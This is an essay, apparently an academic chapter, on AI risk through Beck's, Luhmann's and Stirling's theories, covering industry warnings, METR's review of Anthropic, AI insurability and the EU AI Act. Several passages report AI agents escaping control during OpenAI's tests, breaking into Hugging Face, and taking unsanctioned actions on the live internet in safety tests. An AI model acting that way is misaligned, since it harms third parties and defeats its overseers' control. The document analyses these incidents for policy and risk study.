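Beck expected industries to deny their risks, or to call them unforeseen once the damage was done. The leading AI companies have instead warned the public about their own products. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it.

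Some people think the warnings are a sales technique. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, accused Clark of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would suit Anthropic. Albergotti, a technology journalist, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti cites, agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but considered the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. AI companies now face the charge of scaremongering that Giddens described officials facing, but unlike those officials, they profit from the source of the danger.

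If OpenAI's warnings are only a tactic, the tactic has hurt its legal position. California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Without those warnings, the state would have had less evidence. This does not prove that the warnings were sincere, because OpenAI may not have expected them to be used in court.

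Beck's expectation holds in a modified form. The state alleges that OpenAI warned about AI in general while assuring the public that it tested its own models under strict control and constant oversight. If so, the company admitted the hazard but denied that it was handling it unsafely. Beck's minister with the hamburger also promised that a hazard was being handled safely, and OpenAI's promise fails in the same way when something goes wrong.

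### How much of the danger is speculation?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt that loss of control deserves the attention it gets. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on AI and existential risk, broadly a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They found 233 items, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper to find out how it defined AI, how it estimated when a disaster might happen, and what it assumed about the society in which the disaster would happen.

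Many of the papers described dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous, and tended to assume that machines would become so. Many also offered probabilities. One author put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5% and assumed that it would threaten humanity as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make a guess look objective and give expert status to whoever supplies it. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money or politics that AI depends on. The three researchers concluded that these futures were mostly "wishful worries" (problems that would be nice to have compared with those people actually face) and that policymakers need not prioritize them.

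Bareis and colleagues' complaint about the numbers is fair, and Knight would have recognised it. But showing that 81 papers argue badly does not show that the danger they describe is implausible, since people can give poor reasons for something true. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases behind their sample do not cover every view and seem to leave out many critics. The sample probably also leaves out some of the best arguments on the other side, because AI safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints and company reports.

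Concern about loss of control also does not depend on AI being conscious. It requires only an agent that is good at pursuing a goal and treats human interference as an obstacle. Leonard Dung, a philosopher in the sample, defined the dangerous systems by abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking, which testers can check for without settling what a mind is.

The events of 2026 support this reply. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. People could establish that the agents had broken into Hugging Face without assuming that the agents were conscious or calculating a probability. Loss of control in the broad sense, which had been a forecast, had therefore been documented within two years of the literature search.

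The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the sceptics in the sample, argued that AI would run into physical limits and diminishing returns from research. New evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests otherwise, at least for now. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. The Indian Express also reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

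Bareis and colleagues could answer that they warned about benchmarks because success on tests may not carry over to the world outside. They could add that Anthropic had METR's analysis of bottlenecks redacted, so outsiders cannot check it, as the commentator thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction, a claim that still depends on arguments about systems that do not exist yet. But treating every kind of loss of control as equally speculative is no longer tenable.

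### Who answers for OpenAI's agents

Legal scholars have also taken up Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that the law is losing control of AI. An autonomous agent is not a legal person, so it cannot break the law or fear punishment. Its decisions are also no longer those of the programmers who built the original model. Veitch concludes that its actions are neither legal nor illegal, and that AI is becoming part of a "global irresponsibility apparatus" that even authoritarian governments cannot control.

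California's lawyers avoided this difficulty by suing over human decisions. They allege that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, with protections removed, in an environment that had exploitable flaws. The court therefore does not have to decide whether an agent can intend anything. Veitch's argument would be stronger for agents that no company runs. He discusses software that operates on decentralised networks and manages its own money and computing power, and plaintiffs might struggle to find anyone to sue over what such software does.

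OpenAI's response seems closer to Beck's account. A spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. West German farmers could similarly point out that all their neighbours used pesticides. Every laboratory may have the problem, but that does not settle whether OpenAI's test environment was sound.

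The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. A court might count violations quite differently, and the profits could be worth far more. As of mid-November 2026 no court had ruled on any of these claims, so the case shows that a state can name a responsible party but does not yet show that it can hold one to account.

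The Turin steelworks trial singled out individuals, whereas California blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to people in Florida. The two states are thus trying to assign responsibility both to a company's culture and to an individual, and organised irresponsibility is supposed to prevent both.

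State legislatures have tried to assign responsibility in advance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require them.

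These laws address one part of Beck's problem, because a company with a legal duty to report cannot as easily claim that reporting was somebody else's job. They do less about harms that build up across many companies, because these may never produce a reportable "incident". A deadline also helps only if the company knows that something has happened. OpenAI, for example, says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Auditing whether developers could detect their own escaped agents may therefore do more good than shortening the deadline.

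### Who may define the risk

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of what Beck called relations of definition, because the conditions were public. Anthropic invited METR in and could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and say whether its findings depended on that information. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

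Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full.

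In Beck's examples, publishing information about a risk did not increase it. West German experts who reported average exposure to lead could have published the figures for children near the smelters without putting more lead in the air. A detailed account of how to accelerate AI research, however, might well accelerate it. McCandlish's reason for the omissions could therefore be a good one, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to go public. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable without seeing it.

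The choice of measure mattered too. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. If 1.97 was right, the public sentence was accurate, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it to mean that progress was well short of doubling.

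In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had publicly judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions.

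METR can publicly contradict Anthropic's account of the risk, and has done so more than once, so Anthropic does not have a monopoly on defining it. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its position is still weaker than an inspector's, because it was at Anthropic by invitation and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

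Legal powers do not necessarily give outsiders more access. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and alleges that it responded with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a nonprofit with no power to compel disclosure has seen more of Anthropic's internal information than California has seen of OpenAI's.

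## Whether the risks of AI can be calculated or insured

Beck's test of whether a danger can still be calculated was whether private insurers would cover it. Insurers make their living by pricing risks, so they have good reason to cover any danger they can estimate. Beck took a refusal as an admission that the danger had become too large or too unpredictable for their usual methods. He liked this evidence because insurers are not critics of industry. Insurers also have to pay if they wrongly judge a power station safe, whereas an engineer who makes the same mistake may lose nothing.

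*Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen, 2009) connects the test of insurability to the three features that Beck thought global risks shared. If harm spreads without limit in space or time, an insurer struggles to define what the contract covers. If nobody can calculate the harm, the insurer has no basis for a premium. If money cannot make up for the harm, a payout achieves little.

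### Terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed sociologists to check Beck's test against events. Terrorism is hard to insure because, as Beck pointed out, terrorists look for a society's weak points, whereas accidents happen by chance. Insurers can therefore learn little about where the next attack will be by counting past ones.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers routinely included terrorism in their policies at no extra charge. They then faced claims of around $40 billion. Fifteen days after the attacks, an industry representative told Congress that insurers would become unable to offer such cover. Events up to that point fit Beck's theory very well, but later events fit it less well.

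Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that the insurance system compensated the losses reasonably well. Insurers and the government, which acted as the ultimate manager of the risk, then rebuilt the market so that many organisations could keep buying terrorism cover, although nobody had learned to predict attacks. As late as 2005, an industry witness told Congress that "a lot of what we are doing here on terrorism really is guesswork". Ericson and Doyle concluded that their findings challenged many of Beck's claims about catastrophe and insurability.

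Prices quoted to New Orleans airport, which Bougen takes from testimony to Congress, show how quickly the market for terrorism cover returned. Until the end of September 2001 the airport paid $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against nearly everything, including terrorism, or about $1,070 per million. After 20 September it could get only a policy that excluded war and terrorism. Soon afterwards, one insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, or $9,000 per million, and another offered the same amount of cover at about $6,000 per million. By late October the airport had an offer of a further $100 million at $5,730 per million. Congress did not pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which promised federal help with the losses from a future attack, until the following year.

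Insurers could do this because they did not need to know the probability of an attack. A company that sells $50 million of cover knows the most it can lose on that contract. It can charge a high price, exclude some kinds of damage, avoid insuring too many buildings on one street, and reconsider when the policy expires. A danger may therefore be insurable up to a certain sum even if its probability cannot be calculated.

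An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is also weaker evidence that the risk is incalculable than Beck supposed. One industry representative told Congress in writing that terrorism was not quantifiable, but said in person that it was "at this stage not quantifiable". Insurers who hoped for federal money had a reason to make the problem sound permanent, and one legislator voiced concern that they were taking advantage of Congress. Terrorism cover later became a lucrative business.

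In Beck's defence, private companies did not rebuild the market alone. He wrote in 2002 that private insurers would still help cover terrorism, and that the dispute would be over how businesses, insurers and states should share the costs. That was a good prediction, but it turns a clear test into a matter of degree. Ericson and Doyle also found the system fragile. Insurers' decisions caused shortages of cover and excluded some people, so the industry could add to the uncertainty it was supposed to reduce.

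Selling a policy does not prove that anyone is protected, either. Leigh Johnson's chapter in *The Politics of Uncertainty* describes a $425 million pandemic bond that the World Bank arranged. Investors would lose money only if an outbreak met several conditions, including at least 20 deaths in a second country. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo did not cause that many deaths in a second country, so the investors kept their money and continued to receive interest. Governments paid for the emergency response through aid.

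### What insurers exclude and what they still sell

Insurers now face a similar decision about AI. Most business policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, so they may cover losses that no insurer considered when setting the premium. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Before the September 11 attacks, insurers covered terrorism in much the same way, without charging for it, because they had not imagined an attack on that scale.

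Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to use three standard generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, which supplies policy wording to the industry. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to cover for a company's products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage from it.

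The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, which bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI under policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a defendant could lose cover under this wording merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

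AIG and Great American are among more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions with state regulators. The regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS, which cites the news site The Information. However, AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion and only wanted the option. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who had helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He also argued that underwriters who cannot exclude anything may decline to insure a customer at all. The filings show that insurers are nervous, but they do not yet amount to the refusal to insure that Beck had in mind.

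Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement.

Two studies of the market seem to contradict each other. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight main types of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found a public position on 461 combinations, of which 52.7% were promises of cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions.

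Much of the difference comes from what each map includes. Leung and colleagues counted 14 specialised AI insurance products that most businesses do not own. They accepted an insurer's marketing as evidence of cover, and warned that a count based on actual contracts would be much lower. A business that wants cover for AI errors can probably buy it, but its existing policies may not pay.

Insurers may also refuse to cover AI because they often do not know which models a customer runs, for what purposes, or who checks the results. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025, it found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Beck's theory concerns dangers that nobody can calculate, so it has little to do with cases where the customer might have the relevant records and the insurer may just be unable to see them.

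The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. Its report recommends that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems, a proposal developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the report.

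### From a bad refund to a catastrophe

Whether AI is insurable depends heavily on the size of the loss and on how many customers suffer it at once. An ordinary error can cost very little, as when Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot misled a passenger. CSIS lists much larger cases: a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes all of these to AI confidently generating false content, but criminals deliberately faked the video of Arup's executives, and Anthropic's case was about copyright. Insurers can price such different events separately.

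Insurers already cover many ordinary AI errors. Leung and colleagues judge that "hallucination", in which a model invents facts, meets all six of their conditions for insurability. For example, such errors are fairly random, and one customer's loss usually does not cause another's. Munich Re agrees an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the system falls below it. The insurer can examine the system beforehand.

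An insurer's payouts vary more from year to year when many customers suffer the same loss together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. It should expect 100 losses a year, costing $100 million. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million, so premiums totaling $150 million would almost always cover it. Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and that the only danger is a fault in it that has a 1% chance each year of costing every firm $1 million. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

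One AI provider's failure could realistically cause losses at many firms at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If 1,000 firms each claimed the full $50 million of cover that AIUC offers, the claims would total $50 billion, more than insurers faced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from such a failure. Although Trout and colleagues want a larger AI insurance market, they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers.

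Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. Insurers might make matters worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did after 11 September, when construction projects stalled and airlines could not fly. For disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control, Trout and colleagues suggest a special insurer owned by the AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money in a catastrophe, and government support.

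Beck's test therefore produces different results for different AI hazards. It is most useful for identifying what keeps insurers from covering each one, since better records could help with ordinary errors but would not prevent 10,000 firms from failing at the same time.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have faced uninsurable disasters before. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a nuclear operator's liability for a radiation accident stops at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each operator buys its own insurance, all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that, and the federal government backs them. Private insurers therefore cover damage up to a certain sum, and only the damage above it is uninsurable, although Beck treated nuclear power as uninsured.

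*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap helps victims get compensation quickly but does not limit the harm itself. Losses above the cap fall on taxpayers or on the people whose homes are contaminated. The operator also has less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, because it will never pay their full cost.

CSIS reports a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which a similar arrangement for AI might require about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. A disaster causing $100 billion of direct damage would exhaust both. CSIS adds that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while tens of thousands of organisations have built AI into their work. It is clear which plant failed after a reactor accident, but thousands of firms might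 spend years in court arguing over which of their losses a faulty model update caused.

The nuclear comparison works better for the few companies that develop the most capable models. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout of AIUC proposes that governments require these companies to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety. Trout would not let companies meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored.

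Some evidence suggests that insurers may not be effective safety inspectors. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked for few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. A mutual with few members would have fewer customers to inspect and fewer rivals to undercut it, but those members would also decide how strict it should be.

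### Stirling's four states of knowledge

Insurers, regulators and engineers may lack a reliable probability for different reasons. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, sorts these situations by how confident people are about the possible outcomes and about their probabilities. Following Knight, he distinguishes risk, where people are confident about both, from uncertainty, where they are confident only about the outcomes. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm. Under ignorance, they are confident about neither the outcomes nor the probabilities, and may be taken by surprise.

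After an AI system has read 100,000 invoices for a company, the company can count the mistakes and work out their average cost. Such mistakes are a risk in Stirling's sense, at least until the developer changes the model or suppliers change their invoices.

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is closer to uncertainty than to risk. Engineers can describe the attack and estimate the damage, but they have no series of similar attacks from which to calculate its probability. The same is true of many loss-of-control scenarios. Evidence can move a hazard part of the way towards risk. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. That rate of about 8% applies to those tests and can't be carried over directly to an office where people use the same models for ordinary work.

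Ambiguity is common in the social effects of AI. Suppose a hiring system rejects equal shares of male and female applicants but makes more mistakes about the women. One person may call it fair and another discriminatory. More data will not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what fairness requires.

Nobody can give a current example of ignorance, because anyone who could name the danger would already know about it. Stirling uses past cases, including damage to the ozone layer and BSE, in which the early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment. Ignorance is a particular problem for insurers because they cannot exclude a danger from a policy if they have not thought of it.

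Stirling's categories describe how people regard their knowledge and are not meant to rank hazards objectively, so two experts can put the same danger in different categories. One who thinks that experiments on today's models show how future ones will behave may classify loss of control as uncertainty, while another who doubts this may classify it as ignorance.

### What a probability does to the expected loss

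The choice of probability matters a great deal when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a catastrophe causing $100 billion of direct damage will occur in the next ten years, and their estimates are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The table multiplies each probability by the direct damage and, separately, by $3 trillion, an illustrative figure for the lost economic output that might follow.

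| Probability | Expected loss, direct damage of $100 billion | Expected loss, lost output of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $3 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $300 billion |

Suppose a safety programme costs $5 billion and would halve the probability. If a government counts only direct damage, the programme saves $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion, so it breaks even only on the highest estimate. If the government counts lost output instead, the programme saves $1.5 billion, $15 billion or $150 billion, and is worth buying unless the lowest estimate is right. Deciding which losses to include can matter as much as the disagreement over probability.

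If the government tried to settle the matter by averaging the experts' probabilities, the expected loss would depend on which average it used. The ordinary average is 3.7%, which gives an expected loss of $111 billion in output. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is 1%, which gives $30 billion, almost three-quarters less.

### Should anyone use such numbers?

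The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks people should use probabilities based on poor evidence if they have nothing better. As *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument, policymakers almost always have subjective probabilities of some kind, and ignoring them would mean throwing away the best information available. Roser adds that people can use such probabilities and still choose to be cautious.

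A further argument is that a decision about safety spending implies a judgement about the probability of catastrophe, even if nobody states a number. In the example above, the safety programme breaks even on lost output if that probability is one in 300. A minister who cares about lost output and rejects the programme on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were lower. Judging whether it is above or below one in 300 is also easier than estimating it exactly.

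Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but he objects to combining them into one supposedly objective value. He thinks calculation should inform a decision, not determine it. A 2010 article of his describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave a narrow range of uncertainty or none at all, yet results differed between studies by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. This was one of the most mature fields of risk assessment, so assessments of AI risk are unlikely to do better.

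Precise numbers can also be politically convenient. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* warns that a simple figure reassures people who want business as usual, and that interested parties can choose assumptions that produce the answer they prefer. An AI company might multiply a 0.1% probability by direct damage, while a campaigner might multiply a 10% probability by lost output, and both calculations would be arithmetically correct.

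Stirling wants experts to set out optimistic and pessimistic interpretations separately, with the assumptions behind each. He points to the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee publishes its members' disagreements and still reaches a decision. This seems the better way to use estimates of AI catastrophe. The minister in the example would learn more from all six figures in the table than from their average of 3.7%, and could still compare each one with the break-even point.

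*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to improve the estimates themselves. It argues that AI presents a deeper problem than Knight described, because analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities. It starts from a standard insurance formula, X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the cost of one of them. If catastrophes arrive at a steady average rate that does not affect their cost, the expected total is that rate multiplied by the time and the average cost. But nobody can estimate the average cost without some idea of what might happen.

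Carpenter and colleagues would therefore have one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would then repeat. The researchers expect this to reveal unimagined dangers and also to restrain excessive pessimism, since an underwriter can examine every step that a disaster would require.

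They take their model from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the American government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers could answer by identifying which customers had buildings and workers in the path of the dust.

But insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked only how much the bomb would cost if it went off, not how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both, and likelihood is harder. Detailed stories may make it even harder to estimate. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific, vivid story more probable than a general statement that includes it, although every added detail can only make the story less likely. Underwriters might resist this error better than other people,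 but there would be almost no catastrophes to check their estimates against. They could start with more frequent events, such as break-ins by AI agents during safety tests, and see after a year how close their estimates came.

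## Luhmann on those who decide and those who are affected

Even if underwriters could estimate the chance of a catastrophe accurately, people might still disagree about whether to accept it. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought such disagreements persist because some people make the decision and others have to live with the results. He set out this view in a 1991 book, translated into English in 1993 as *Risk: A Sociological Theory*. Unlike Beck, who started from the hazards that industry produces, Luhmann started from how people explain harm.

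### The umbrella

Luhmann called a possible harm a risk if people attribute it to their own decision, and a danger if they attribute it to anything else, including somebody else's decision. *Unlocking Luhmann*, a dictionary of his concepts, illustrates this with an umbrella. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet in the rain was a danger, because a walker could blame only the weather. Getting wet in the same rain is now a risk, because the walker has decided not to carry an umbrella.

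The umbrella also brings a new risk, because the walker may lose it. Luhmann concluded that no choice is entirely safe. Drivers who slow down to avoid a crash may arrive late, or be hit by someone in more of a hurry. He therefore contrasted risk with danger rather than with safety, which he thought people value and aim for but never fully reach.

People have not always attributed harm to decisions. *Risiko* (Japp 2000), a German introduction to the subject, traces the vocabulary of risk to twelfth-century long-distance trade and insurance, when people increasingly blamed losses on the merchants who undertook the ventures rather than on fate.

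An attribution can also change after the event. When something goes wrong, decision-makers may complain that they had poor information or that others share the blame. And people may treat doing nothing as a decision if they think it was clear what somebody should have done. Luhmann concluded that a sociologist has to ask who is making the attribution, because there is no fact of the matter about whether something is a "risk" or a "danger".

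### Why information does not end the argument

Smokers accept the risk of smoking because they chose it, but they object to air that other people have polluted, even when they know that smoking may harm them more.

Suppose a company wants to build a power plant, and its engineers calculate that the chance of a serious accident is one in a million a year. The neighbours object, so the engineers add a safety system that cuts the chance to one in ten million. The company still chooses to run the risk, and the neighbours still face a danger they did not choose. They may even be more worried than before, because they have learned about another system that could fail.

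West Germany's long dispute over nuclear power seems to support Luhmann. Japp points out that much of the population kept rejecting the technology for years, although the calculated probability of a major accident was extremely low. He describes a "catastrophe threshold", beyond which people will not accept a possible disaster, however improbable. People also argued for years over whether the Krümmel nuclear plant caused leukaemia, and only those directly affected agreed with one another.

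This evidence is not decisive, because the neighbours of a nuclear plant are excluded from the decision and also face an unusually frightening kind of accident, and either could explain why low probabilities don't reassure them. *Unlocking Luhmann* goes too far in claiming that no rational argument can convince affected people that a risk is negligible. Passengers board aircraft that other people designed, and a neighbour who has misread an emissions figure may well change her mind when corrected. Luhmann's point holds better in the weaker form that information can change people's estimate of a hazard without giving them a say in the decision.

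A referendum on the plant would give the neighbours a say, though those who lost the vote might still feel that others had decided for them.

### Who decides to build a frontier model?

A developer's executives decide whether to train and release a frontier model. Investors decide to fund it, and governments decide to permit and often promote it. Customers also make decisions. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a court filing takes the risk that it will invent a case. But an illustrator whose clients switch to the same model faces a danger, as does a patient whose hospital lets an AI agent handle medical records. One person can be in both positions, like a programmer who uses a model every day and loses her job because other people use it.

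In July 2026 OpenAI took a risk by testing agents that could attack other computers. For Hugging Face, which had no part in planning the test, the same agents were a danger. Those who decide and those who are affected would be in different positions even in a catastrophe that killed everyone. The developers would die too, but they would have had a choice and stood to gain the most if things had gone well.

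Developers often argue that somebody else will build the technology if they don't. In Luhmann's terms, this turns a risk into a danger. A harm counts as a risk of a decision only if it would not occur without that decision, so a developer who believes the harm is coming anyway can attribute it to the environment. Holding back then looks like the risky choice, because a less careful company might take the lead.

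The argument depends partly on the factual claim that a rival would build an equally dangerous model anyway. Suppose a company believes there is a 90% chance that a rival will do so within a year if the company stops. If that is right, stopping has only a 10% chance of preventing such a model that year, though it might still delay a rival that does build one. But the rival may be building mainly because it expects the company to build. Three developers could each truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, even though they could prevent the harm by all stopping together. Each would then see a danger created by the other two, much as in Beck's organised irresponsibility.

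Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down fits this analysis. He treated the pace of development as a decision, but one that the companies have to make jointly.

Refusing a technology is also a decision, and it creates dangers for people who did not make it. If a government bans a model that would have helped researchers find a treatment, patients may die as a result. Building and refusing are not necessarily equally dangerous, since a government can lift a ban next year but a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

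*Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk* (Kusche, 2023) applies Luhmann's distinction to the public debate about AI. It cites a review of seven prominent statements on AI ethics, all of which discussed only how to develop AI well, not whether to develop it at all. If AI is inevitable, people can blame developers for a bad design but not for the decision to build.

Kusche also thought that talk of risk made the subject less political. When officials describe an unknown consequence as a research problem, they imply that experts will eventually solve it. Opponents of nuclear power rejected that assumption. They found their own experts and took the disagreement among experts as proof that nobody understood the danger well enough. Kusche saw no comparable conflict over AI "in sight" but allowed that this might change. It has since changed, at least in the courts, where California is suing OpenAI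 over dangers to the public.

### How the EU AI Act defines harm

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has four tiers of risk, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Chatbots and deepfakes fall into a limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems are in the minimal-risk tier.

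For a 2024 study of how the Act defines harm, Kusche compared the agreed text with the European Commission's draft of April 2021, the Council's revision of December 2022 and the Parliament's amended draft of June 2023. Kusche also used a leaked table from the final negotiations, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, and an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines.

Earlier laws on nuclear power and genetic engineering concentrated on health, safety and the environment. The AI Act also covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and Kusche found that it treats every possible harm as harm to a fundamental right. Kusche argued that this leads to paradoxes in each of the three dimensions Luhmann used to analyse communication: temporal, factual and social.

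The time dimension concerns how people connect the present with an uncertain future. Law is supposed to make the future more predictable, and the drafters used fundamental rights as a fixed standard for judging AI. But they wanted a new law because AI might make those rights less secure. The standard also isn't entirely fixed, because courts weigh rights against one another case by case and often allow some restrictions.

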